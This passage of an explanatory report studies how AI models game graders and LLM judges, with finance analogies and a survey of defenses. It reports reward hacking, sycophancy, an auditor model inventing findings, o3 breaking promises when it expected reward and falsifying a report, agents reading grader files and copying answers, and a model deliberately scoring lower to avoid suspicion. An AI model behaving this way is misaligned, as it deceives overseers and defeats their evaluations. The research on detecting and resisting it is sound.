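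If flattering answers score one standard deviation above the others but make up only 1% of answers, they score 0.99 above the average, and the gain is 0.0099k. When they make up half of the answers, they score only 0.5 above the average, but the gain is 0.25k, about 25 times as large. Flattery therefore spreads slowly while it is rare, then quickly, then slowly again once almost every answer contains it. The Beam developers found that a habit's frequency before reinforcement learning helped to predict its frequency afterwards, but that training could change that frequency greatly. Their predictions improved when they also accounted for how well the habit scored.

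Soubki and colleagues saw similar selection inside a model. They trained it on grade-school math problems for 20 steps and tracked three internal features, which are patterns of activity in the network. At the start, one feature was associated with correct answers, one with wrong answers, and one with neither. These initial associations matched the direction in which training changed each feature, though not the size of the change. The features leveled off early, while the model's accuracy kept improving. This order fits Prediction 2, that easy changes come first and accuracy later, but nobody has shown that these features represent anything superficial.

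A manager who deliberately replaces "declined" with "softened" has to predict which words the software scores poorly, and the prediction may be wrong. Training doesn't require this prediction, because it tries many variations and reinforces the ones that score well.

### How far a score can be pushed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of how training against a grader affects quality. Asking people to rate answers at every stage of training would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against a smaller model's score and tracked the larger model's score, which they treated as the true reward.

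They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the grader picks the best one, so the language model itself never changes. Reinforcement learning changes the language model. For both, they measured how far the resulting answers had moved from the original ones with the KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed these curves:

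best-of-n: true reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true reward = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly overoptimization reduces it. Both vary with the method and the reward model. The table shows best-of-n for an invented case with α = 1 and β = 0.25, using the formula KL = log n − (n − 1)/n to find the number of samples, n.

| d | KL divergence | Samples per question | True reward |
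|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The true reward peaks at d = 2 and returns to its starting level at d = 4. The grader's score keeps rising throughout, so the model would appear to be improving. But best-of-n rarely gets far past the peak, because nobody is likely to generate 24 million answers to one question.

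Reinforcement learning can get there more easily, although it looks safer because, with the same coefficients, its curve would not peak until d is about 20. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the steps roughly doubled d. With best-of-n, going from d = 2 to d = 4 takes more than 100,000 times as many samples. When compared by the grader's score instead of by d, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

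Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000.

For quality to decline, the grader must make errors other than random noise, such as overrating a type of answer that was rare in its training data. If its score were just true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, answers with higher scores would still be better on average, though by less than the scores suggested. If the noise and true quality had equal variance, each extra point of score would mean half a point more quality on average.

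Training the grader on more data or making it larger raised the true reward. A more capable writer did not make overoptimization worse, since the true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point for writers with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. But these were small models of the GPT-3 generation, and the "true" reward came from another model that may have shared some of the grader's mistakes.

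The filings show no equivalent of the downward half of this curve. LM scores became less informative about share returns, but the studies of filings did not find that better scores had come to indicate worse companies. Companies may not have changed their wording enough to reach that point, since the measured changes were small.

### How much data a grader needs

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data behind the grader. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons the grader learned from and K is the KL divergence the developer allows, the best attainable gain is roughly proportional to

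√min(log M, K).

The smaller of the two limits the improvement. If a developer allows little movement away from the original model, some of the possible improvement goes unused. Allowing much more than log M adds no improvement and risks overoptimization, because the grader has too little information to tell the best answers from those that only look best.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the people. Smaller graders learned from 600 to 300,000 of its choices, then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For the smallest grader, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. The trend held with enough added noise to reverse about a third of the labels.

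More data therefore helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. If the proportionality held exactly, starting from 600 comparisons and collecting 500 times as many would raise the attainable gain by about 40%, and doubling the gain would take 600⁴ comparisons, or about 130 billion. The exact shape of the relationship is less certain, because a curve in log M fitted the smallest grader's results almost as well (99.0%). Aouad and colleagues also selected and reweighted existing answers instead of training a model, so the rule still needs to be tested in real reinforcement learning.

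### Habits that training strengthened

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train directly on choices between answers, without a separate reward model. Overoptimization occurred there too, and the formula used for reinforcement learning fitted the results well when GPT-4's verdicts were used as a proxy for true quality. These curves show that quality can fall, but not what the model is doing instead. One of the simplest possibilities is that it is writing longer answers.

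Smaller models relied more on length in these experiments, as did models that training had kept closer to their starting points. That supports Prediction 2, because it suggests that a model relies on an easy feature most when it has little capacity or little room to learn anything harder. Adding a correction for length did not eliminate the overoptimization and may have made it worse. The models presumably found other ways to raise the score.

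In the best-known case of flattery, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on April 24 and 25, 2025, that praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers, and that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Frankel and Kartik recommend relying less on measures that are easy to inflate, and the update did roughly the opposite.

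In OpenAI's tests before release, the update did well on the standard evaluations, and a small group of users liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the problem because its measures included the same thumbs-up ratings, and a model that had learned to earn approval would do well on those. No test in the release process tracked flattery.

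This was not a controlled experiment, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI published no figures for how often either version flattered users. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, which fits the later account. The episode also resembles Prediction 7, since an answer that validates a user's doubts leaves out the objection that might have earned a thumbs-down. Nobody has counted these omissions.

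*Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic that trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. The researchers first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, then switched to a pass-or-fail reward on targets in which they had planted a behavior. The auditor gamed both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established. A reward based on comparing two investigations held up better.

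The auditor exaggerated bad news, while companies play it down. Gaming takes whatever form the scorer rewards, so a developer who looks only for cheerful language will miss some of it. The auditor's overclaiming also supports half of Prediction 3, that gaming will be large where false text is easy to produce and goes unpenalized. An unsupported finding took less work than a real one, and the first rewards did not deter it.

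*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at a 2026 machine learning conference, reports similar behavior in four controlled environments. Models learned to overclaim that their answers were correct and to copy text that automatic metrics would reward. Sometimes their ordinary performance held steady or improved as these shortcuts became more common, so a developer who tracked only that performance would have thought the training was successful. Some shortcuts also spread through further training or became harder to remove.

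### Attaching an optimizer to a biased judge

A program can optimize against an LLM judge without changing any model's parameters. In systems Wahi ran for contract and compliance review, a program repeatedly rewrote an AI agent's instructions and kept the versions that scored better. One judge checked whether the agent's explanations agreed with those of human reviewers, but gave too much credit for certain standard terms. The program changed the instructions so that every explanation began with a block of these terms. The explanations' pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at identifying defects.

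This is a clear example of an easy-to-change feature changing while the substance stays the same, as in Prediction 2. It only partly supports Prediction 4. The explanation score clearly lost information, but Wahi does not report how well the judge agreed with experts on each criterion before and after, so we can't tell whether the damage was limited to the feature that the program gamed. Gao and colleagues' experiments can't settle this either, because they tracked a single overall reward.

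Another failure in the same systems is better evidence for Prediction 7. A data error had labeled a contract as compliant even though it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent correctly flagged the omission, and the judge marked its answer wrong. The program then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the score but made the agent worse at its job. Optimization removed both the warning and the knowledge behind it, whereas a company that stops publishing forecasts still knows what it expects to earn.

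The same problem appeared when Wahi tuned a judge instead of an agent. The judge's ratings of code matched the reference ratings exactly in 80% of the 15 cases used for tuning, but in only 52% of the full set of 54.

These results come from one engineer's field report, and most of the test sets were small. None of the listed test sets is the right size to produce both pass rates for explanations (23.1% would fit 3 out of 13 cases, and 80.0% would fit 12 out of 15). The rise is too large to dismiss, but it is not a reliable estimate of how much gaming to expect elsewhere.

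### When a model acts on its beliefs about the grader

The habits described so far don't require the model to know anything about its grader. But a model that can work out what the grader rewards has an advantage on almost any task, so training may reinforce that ability too. Højmark and colleagues call the result reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

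Reward-seeking is hard to detect in normal use. If the grader rewards what users want, a model that serves users and a model that serves the grader behave identically. The promise-keeping experiment on OpenAI's o3 avoided this problem by giving copies of the model opposite beliefs about the grader.

Højmark and colleagues also ran a larger set of tests on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. As before, the invented documents gave the grader and another authority opposite preferences, and a second set of documents swapped them. The other authority was the community of users, OpenAI's leadership, or invented European Union regulations.

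The design requires the two authorities to want opposite things, so that a model can't satisfy one by assuming that it agrees with the other. In early trials, the researchers described only one authority's preference, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style that it had read was required by EU law. It had reasoned that the leadership must want the company to follow the law.

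They trained 36 copies of each of four saved versions of o3, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and ran them on 14 coding tasks. From the earliest version to the latest, the models increasingly sided with the grader against each of the other three authorities. When the conflict did not involve the grader, for example between users and the leadership, the models' preference changed little. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents or more obedient in general. The increase was clear on two of the four main tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

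The method also passed most of a check in which the right answers were known in advance. The researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please users, the grader or the leadership. The method identified the right authority for the second and third copies on all four main tasks, but the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of them. A separate comparison set original models against versions trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted a style choice by an average of 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

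The promise experiment comes close to the test Prediction 3 calls for, in which writers face the same task but only some of them lose by being dishonest. The late version of o3 broke its promise far more often when it believed finishing the task would be rewarded than when it believed honesty would be. A second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern. These results support the idea that penalizing false text restrains gaming. But the model only believed honesty would be rewarded and never faced an actual penalty, and the documents changed the leadership's preference at the same time.

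The results also weaken the contrast between a model and a manager. Early in training, selection can shape a model's behavior without the model having any beliefs about its reader. But a late version of o3 adjusted its behavior to what it had learned about its grader, much as the fund manager Luke Ellis adjusted his vocabulary to what he knew about trading software.

### Why varied training may favor seeking reward

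Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

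Suppose a developer runs 10,000 training updates, split evenly among the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 1,000 updates in which to spread if there are ten kinds, but only ten updates if there are a thousand. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all 10,000 updates, however many kinds there are. This habit may start out much rarer than the tricks, and the Beam equation implies that a rare habit spreads slowly at first. The tricks are therefore likely to take over before it becomes common when there are few kinds of task, but when there are many, no trick gets enough updates to compete with it.

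*Physics of RL* finds a regular trade-off of this kind in its simplified model. No matter how unlikely reward-seeking is at the start, enough variety in training lets it dominate by the end.

Trying to do what the user asked also works on every kind of task, so more varied training should strengthen that habit as well as reward-seeking. Reward-seeking gets more reward only where the grader's judgment differs from what the user or developer wants, so the grader's accuracy matters as much as the variety of the tasks. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding more kinds of task may not remove reward-seeking once it is there, because a reward-seeker that predicts the grader correctly gets full marks on the new tasks too.

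The o3 results don't test the theory, because nobody varied the mix of tasks. A direct test would train some copies of a model on a few kinds of task and others on many, with the same number of updates and equally accurate graders, and then measure reward-seeking in each copy.

### Getting at the grader itself

Managers can change what an investor's software reads, but they can't look up its scoring rule or the expected answer. AI agents can sometimes access the grading files on the computers they work on. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that early and late versions of o3 searched for or read the grader in up to a third of samples.

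In Wahi's systems, agents found saved results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers, scoring 100% on a set of 47 contract cases. With the saved files removed and the tools disabled, they scored 68.1%. The copying was detectable from the perfect score, because one of the 47 cases had a faulty reference answer that no honest analysis could produce.

The seven predictions don't really cover this kind of gain, because it has nothing to do with better writing. It also affects verifiers. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an independent testing organization, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. They also describe a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because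 a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

The Mythos case came to light because the model wrote down its reasoning, and developers can't count on models doing that. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

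## Defenses that change the scorer

A developer who discovers that writers are gaming a scorer can try to repair or replace it. Most tests of such repairs replay tricks that researchers already know. They show whether those tricks still work, but not what writers will do in response to the repair, which can be very different. Zhao and colleagues did not discover that judges accept nearly empty answers until a training run collapsed. The model being trained had cut its answers to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words) with no reasoning, and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept passing them even though it agreed closely with people on ordinary answers.

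### Correcting for length and style

AlpacaEval's developers at first made no correction for length, because people in the data they had studied preferred longer answers too. Once the leaderboard was public, it became clear that AI systems could exploit the judge's preference much further than a human one. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore asked what a chatbot's win rate would be if its answers were as long as those of the reference model. They fitted this regression to the judge's verdicts:

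log-odds of winning = model term + φ × tanh(length difference ÷ its standard deviation) + question term.

The model term measures how good the chatbot is, and the question term accounts for some questions being harder than others. The coefficient φ measures how much the judge rewards length. Because tanh flattens out, the tenth extra paragraph adds less to the length term than the first. Setting the length term to zero and recalculating gives the corrected win rate. A hypothetical chatbot has a model term of −0.4 and a φ of 1, and gives answers one standard deviation longer than the reference model's. Ignoring the question term, its raw win rate is 59% and its corrected rate is 40%.

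Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be either concise or as detailed as possible. The table shows some of the resulting win rates.

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Corrected, concise | Corrected, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
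| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |

They report that the typical variation between prompts, relative to the average score, fell from about 25% to 10%. The correction was less uniform than this drop implies. It worked well for the first two models, but Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4 still gained 12 percentage points from being wordy, down from 14 or 15. Measured in odds, their advantage fell from about threefold to twofold. Some of the remaining gain may be deserved, since a model that tries to include every detail can add useful ones.

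The corrected ranking also matched people's votes on Chatbot Arena more closely. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Commercial models, which often wrote shorter answers, mostly moved up, and open models trained on preferences fell the most. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers having exploited the length bias, as Prediction 2 would suggest. But the same models might have learned to write long answers from their own reward models, even if no developer was trying to score well on AlpacaEval.

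Dubois and colleagues also tried to game the correction itself. They shortened some of GPT-4's answers in a pattern that made the regression attribute poor quality to length, which raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then adopted a version that limits how much the regression can attribute to length. Against that version, the same trick reached only 12.2%, which is still more than triple the original rate. The trick worked much better against a simpler correction that averages separate win rates for longer and shorter answers. It raised that correction's score by 40.8 points, even though the correction had done respectably in the ordinary tests.

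The regression also needs both long and short answers from a model, which some models don't provide. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that without both, the regression can't estimate how length affects the model's win rate. If nearly all the answers are long, the corrected score is a guess about answers the model never wrote, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. Prompting such a model for shorter answers might help.

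Chatbot Arena applies a similar method, called style control, to human votes. Its regression includes the difference between two models' scores, along with differences in the length and formatting of their answers, such as headings, bold type and lists. Arena can then rank models as if their answers looked alike. This reduces the reward for longer or more heavily formatted answers, but models can still gain from anything the regression doesn't include, such as flattery or unearned confidence. It can also remove credit for a list that made an answer easier to follow.

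Both corrections suit leaderboards better than training. A leaderboard compares finished models, and a known bias can be estimated from thousands of verdicts. A model in training keeps changing and can learn to exploit a feature that nobody has corrected for. In the experiments on training directly from choices between answers, a length correction did not stop overoptimization.

### Retraining a judge on its mistakes

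Another approach is to train the judge on the kind of answer it got wrong. Zhao and colleagues started with 160,000 graded answers released by another team. They had GPT-4o-mini write new step-by-step solutions for 20,000 of these examples and kept only the first sentence of each, which usually announces a plan without solving anything. They labeled these fragments as wrong and trained two Qwen models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, on the combined data. None of the ten nearly empty responses used in the tests appeared among the fragments.

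The retrained judges made very few errors on those responses, but much of the improvement came from training on ordinary grading examples. Adding the fragments helped most where that training still left errors. On the general reasoning questions, the original 7-billion-parameter model accepted one of the test responses 23.2% of the time. A version trained on the 160,000 ordinary examples accepted it 11.0% of the time, and a version trained on the fragments as well accepted it 2.9% of the time. On a set of questions from many subjects, the ordinary examples alone reduced the average error rate from 9.0% to 0.1%.

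The smaller retrained judge agreed with human graders about as well as any judge tested, with a kappa of 0.90 on 500 ordinary answers. It therefore was not avoiding empty answers by rejecting nearly everything.

The results show that the repair carries over to similar responses, since the fragments were full sentences and some of the test responses were not words. But all of them resemble the start of an answer. Zhao and colleagues suggest also studying phrases that come at the end, such as ones implying that the writer has checked the work. The test also used a fixed list of ten responses. A harder test would train a new model against the repaired judge for as long as the original run and have experts grade its answers.

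In adversarial training, developers search for answers that the scorer overrates, label them correctly, retrain the scorer on them, and repeat. Each round should make the next weakness harder to find. Labeling is the expensive part. Marking an empty answer as wrong takes no expertise, but once the easy tricks are gone, the overrated answers will be plausible ones with subtle errors. The judge was supposed to replace specialists and verifiers, but the developer will then need one or the other for each label.

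### Using several judges

If one judge is unreliable, a developer can ask it several times or ask several different judges. Repeated votes from one judge correct only its random errors. If it accepts a certain bad answer 30% of the time, a majority of five independent votes will accept that answer only 16% of the time. But if it accepts the answer 70% of the time, the majority will accept it 84% of the time. This helps explain why Zhao and colleagues found that majority voting did not reliably protect judges from empty answers and sometimes made them more vulnerable. Asking judges to reason step by step before deciding had the same mixed results.

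Averaging different judges helps more, to the extent that they make different mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* implies an error correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, averaging nine equally accurate judges halves the variance of the error, but averaging a thousand would remove only 56% of it, because the judges share the other 44%.

Even that estimate is probably optimistic when a writer adapts, because it describes judges' mistakes on answers that nobody had optimized against the whole panel. A model trained on the panel's average score can raise that score by finding answers that all the judges overrate, and a larger panel does not help with those answers.

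A stricter rule is to accept an answer only if every judge does. If three judges each accept a bad answer 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, only 0.8% of bad answers get through. But if each also rejects 10% of good answers, the panel will reject 27% of them. If the judges tend to make the same errors, the panel would reject fewer good answers but accept more bad ones. An ensemble can make gaming harder, but a developer can't tell how much harder from the number of judges alone.

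Agreement between judges is also ambiguous. When Dubois and colleagues used GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges, all three ranked five models in the same order, which may reflect real quality, a shared preference for certain styles, or both. Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, while the other two gave it 32.7% and 28.2%, but it also gave higher win rates to most of the other models.

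### Does a more capable judge solve the problem?

Many developers expect these weaknesses to disappear as models improve, and there is some evidence for this on questions with an objectively correct answer. Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the correct answers much better than GPT-4o did. But Zhao and colleagues found that larger judges were often easier to fool with empty answers, and that mid-sized judges offered the best balance of accuracy and robustness.

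Research proposals are harder to judge because no answer key exists when the judge has to decide. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models share experienced researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety research. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on scores, and the benchmark kept only the 92 pairs on which they reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human expert would agree with the labels 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

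With 92 pairs, random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and the best model was picked from several. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model had any skill, but good evidence that it was worse than the experts.

A model that disagrees with the experts could occasionally be right. To find out, someone would have to carry out a sample of the proposals and compare the results. TASTE also measures how well a judge does when nobody is trying to mislead it, so a developer who used such a judge to train a model to write proposals should expect the judge to do worse.

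Instructions can matter as much as capability. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether models could tell sound research proposals from unsound ones, as judged by experts. With ordinary instructions, Llama 3.3 70B accepted all the sound proposals but caught only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With stricter instructions, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but accepted only 74.4% of the sound ones. This was better than random rejection, which would have turned away equal shares of both. But the model still missed nearly half the unsound proposals, and a conference that used it would reject about a quarter of its sound submissions.

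### Filters for manipulated text

A filter checks a text for signs of manipulation before the judge grades it. Al Masoud and colleagues' survey of security and LLM judges, which selected 45 works from 863, covers judges both as targets of attack and as tools for detecting threats. But a filter that uses a language model is another scorer, and a writer who learns what it flags can rewrite the text until it passes.

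Filters work best on material that has no honest purpose. A paper's readers never need instructions printed in invisible text, so a conference can remove anything a person would not see on the page, whatever it says. But honest writers use confident phrasing too, so a filter that removes it will also remove well-founded confidence.

When manipulation is rare, a filter can also flag more honest papers than manipulated ones. Suppose 20 of 10,000 submitted papers contain hidden instructions, and a filter catches 60% of those but also flags 1% of honest papers. It will flag 12 manipulated papers and about 100 honest ones. A conference could use such a filter to choose papers for a closer look, but it could not fairly reject a paper just because the filter flagged it. A developer can tolerate more false alarms in training, where discarding a good answer does little harm. But if the developer lowers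 the reward for flagged answers instead of discarding them, the model may learn to avoid the filter rather than to stop gaming the judge.

### Secret and rotating criteria

The managers who cut LM-negative words could look them up because Loughran and McDonald had published their list. If they had instead sold it privately to a few funds, companies would have taken longer to discover it, but other researchers could not have reproduced the original results or shown that many of the words carried no information. Measured use of the words fell by 5% to 7%, so the scrutiny gained by publishing the list probably outweighed the accuracy lost.

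The balance can be different when people have more to gain from each decision. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, recount a case that Bloomberg reported in 2015 about a lender that used phone data to approve loans. A fraudster studied the lender's decisions for several months with 30 SIM cards, worked out how it chose borrowers, and took $30,000 in a day. Secrecy had protected the lender only until somebody thought the rule was worth discovering.

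Secrecy also conflicts with people's claim to know how others judge them. The European Union's data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems. A job applicant who can't see the criteria has no good way to contest a rejection or learn what to improve. A model in training has no such claim, so hiding the criteria from it has little downside for the developer. Secrecy also achieves less in training, because training reinforces whatever scores well even if the model doesn't know why. It may still matter for a model that adjusts its behavior to its beliefs about the grader, as the later versions of o3 did.

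Rotation is meant to limit what writers can gain even if they know all the possible criteria. In the inflation model, a writer adds w/c points of inflation. Imagine that a reader picks one of four rubrics at random after the writer has finished, and that each rubric rewards a different trick. Each trick then raises the score only a quarter of the time, so the writer adds a quarter as much of each. But rotation doesn't reduce the use of a trick that raises the score under every rubric, and a confident tone might well be one.

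The protection is also weaker in training. Over thousands of updates, a model receives rewards under all four rubrics, which has roughly the same effect as training on their average. If the tricks have no downside, the model can learn all of them. Rotation can also be unfair to people, because two equally good applicants may get different results depending on the rubric.

A more promising use of secrecy is to keep one judge out of training. The model can't adapt to scores it never receives, so a widening gap between the training judge's scores and the hidden judge's is a sign of overoptimization. This sign is less reliable if the two judges share weaknesses, or if the developer keeps choosing model versions by the hidden judge's score, since each choice passes on a little information about what that judge scores highly.

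### Measuring what each feature costs to fake

All these defenses respond to gaming after somebody has noticed or imagined it. Björkegren and colleagues instead measured in advance how easily people could change each feature, then chose a scoring rule that took those changes into account. In their field experiment in Kenya, 1,557 participants installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated those that lenders use to decide on small loans. About 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan through such apps at the time.

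The usual approach is to re-estimate a rule after people game it. Björkegren and colleagues show how this can fail in a simulation with three features, of which the most informative is also the easiest to fake. The ordinary rule has an average squared error of 0.25 on the original data, but more than 4,000 once people respond to it. Retraining shifts the weight to other features, people respond again, and the error is about 1,500. The next round produces a rule close to the first. After a thousand rounds, retraining still alternates between bad rules, although each fits the data it was trained on. A rule designed to anticipate gaming fits the original data worse, with an error of 7.3, but its error stays near 7 when people respond.

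These numbers come from an example chosen to show the danger, whereas Frankel and Kartik's example stabilized after a few rounds. Simulations based on the Kenyan data fell between the two, with retraining coming close to the gaming-aware rule's performance after about four rounds and then getting worse again.

To design such a rule for real people, the researchers needed to know how hard each feature was to change. In some weeks, they paid participants the same amount whatever they did, which showed how they normally behaved. In other weeks, the app offered randomly chosen rewards for changing one habit, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the study, adds that the team held focus groups to find the most effective ways to change each habit and discussed such methods with participants when they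 joined. This made the experiment a tougher test, because people who game real systems also share what works.

The model of behavior is the inflation model with one cost for each habit:

observed behavior = natural behavior + weight ÷ cost.

The number of texts people sent was very easy to manipulate, responding 49 times as strongly to rewards as the number of people they called during working hours. Habits that depended on other people, such as receiving calls, were harder to change than those that didn't. Complex measures, such as how much a person's talk time varied, were harder to change than simple averages. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behavior as those at the 10th.

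The standard rule for guessing income added 0.625 cents to a person's payment for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text. Given the estimated costs of changing these behaviors, it would lead an average person to make about one more call and send 11 fewer texts a week. The gaming-aware rule kept most of the weight on outgoing calls, at 0.542 cents, but cut the penalty for outgoing texts to 0.107 cents. It also stopped counting incoming texts and put some weight on evening texts, which were slightly harder to manipulate.

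In the last stage, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners. Some saw only the offer, while others also saw the exact rule and had a calculator for working out their payment. The table gives the typical payment error (root mean squared error) for all the guessed characteristics together.

| Situation | Standard rule | Gaming-aware rule |
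|---|---|---|
| No reward for changing behavior | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Reward, rule hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward, rule disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Designing the scorer to withstand gaming reduced accuracy by about 2% when nobody had a reason to game. When participants knew the rule, the design reduced the error by 11%, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. When the rule was hidden, the scorer designed to withstand gaming and the ordinary one performed almost equally.

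Björkegren and colleagues calculate that disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. Replacing it with a disclosed gaming-aware rule increased error by only 9.3% compared with the hidden standard rule. The gaming-aware rule did about 11% worse when disclosed than when hidden. By either calculation, it removed about half of the error added by disclosure, so it could considerably help a lender or public agency that must explain its decisions.

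Some of the results behind the average are weak. For income alone, the gaming-aware rule did better by $0.19, but the difference could easily be chance. Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income, which implies that paying everyone the same amount would have produced an error of about $3.62, roughly as good as the disclosed standard rule's $3.68. It may have been better not to use the score for income at all.

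Each challenge lasted only a week, and the rules used at most three features so that people could read them on a small screen. Participants who saw a rule mostly moved in the direction it rewarded, but few of the individual changes were statistically significant. With months to practice, they might have found easier methods. Still, this is the strongest evidence for any defense that changes the scorer, because real people with money at stake knew the rule and could respond to it.

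A developer could run a similar experiment on an LLM judge. The developer would reward a model for one feature at a time, such as length, formatting, expressions of certainty or the number of sources cited, and measure how much that feature increased while experts checked whether quality improved too. Features that rose quickly without better quality would get less weight in the rubric. Rough estimates of how easily each feature changes might be enough to start with. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards, and used the predictions to estimate how hard each behavior was to change. These estimates had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured values, but in simulations, rules based on them did substantially better than the standard rule for one characteristic and about as well for another.

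The estimates of how hard each feature is to fake would need regular updating, though. A measurement from before GPT-3 would have found that rewording a whole annual report took days of work. The method also depends on some features being harder to fake than others. In Kenya, a person who wanted more incoming calls had to persuade somebody to call. A language model can produce headings, hedges, confident claims and descriptions of careful checking with almost equally little effort, so a rule that weights features by how hard they are to fake would help little unless it included something the model can't simply write.

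## Defenses that check the content or make false text costly

A verifier such as a test suite can catch false claims that an LLM judge might accept. A language model can easily write that it ran every test, but confident wording can't make a failing program pass. Penalties can also deter false claims in texts that nobody checks, as long as writers can't predict which texts will be checked. Finance has used both verification and penalties for far longer than AI developers have.

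### Audited figures beside the story

An auditor compares a company's figures with evidence that its managers don't fully control, such as bank confirmations and inventory counts. The auditor also reads the MD&A for conflicts with those figures but gives no opinion on it. An investor can also compare the filing's tone with the figures. Suppose companies whose revenue fell by 5% typically use 2.0 LM-negative words per 100, and one of them uses 1.4. Its managers may have good reasons to expect a recovery, but the investor can use the gap to decide what to ask about.

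The comparison is cheap because the company has already paid for the audit. It can't help with subjects that have no audited figure, such as the prospects of an unreleased product. It also becomes less useful if all companies soften their language at the same time, because the typical wording shifts.

Keren Bar-Hava, a business professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, studied 108 MD&As from 27 large US companies for 2021 to 2024. According to The D&O Diary, a blog on executives' legal liability, she found that their tone became more positive even when performance declined, and that the worst performers often wrote the most positive reports. She then had ChatGPT and Gemini score 80 MD&As for signs of manipulation, as she explains on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Companies with weak finances scored significantly higher.

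Part of that result is built into the score, because one of the signs is upbeat language despite poor finances, which a company with good finances can't show. The two models' scores were highly correlated, but the models may share the same mistakes. Ervine (2025), in *Writing MD&A for Robots*, suggests that companies may want to check how their own disclosures score, which would turn the index into another target. A more robust version would take the financial results from the audited tables and use a model only to rate the tone.

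### What liability reaches

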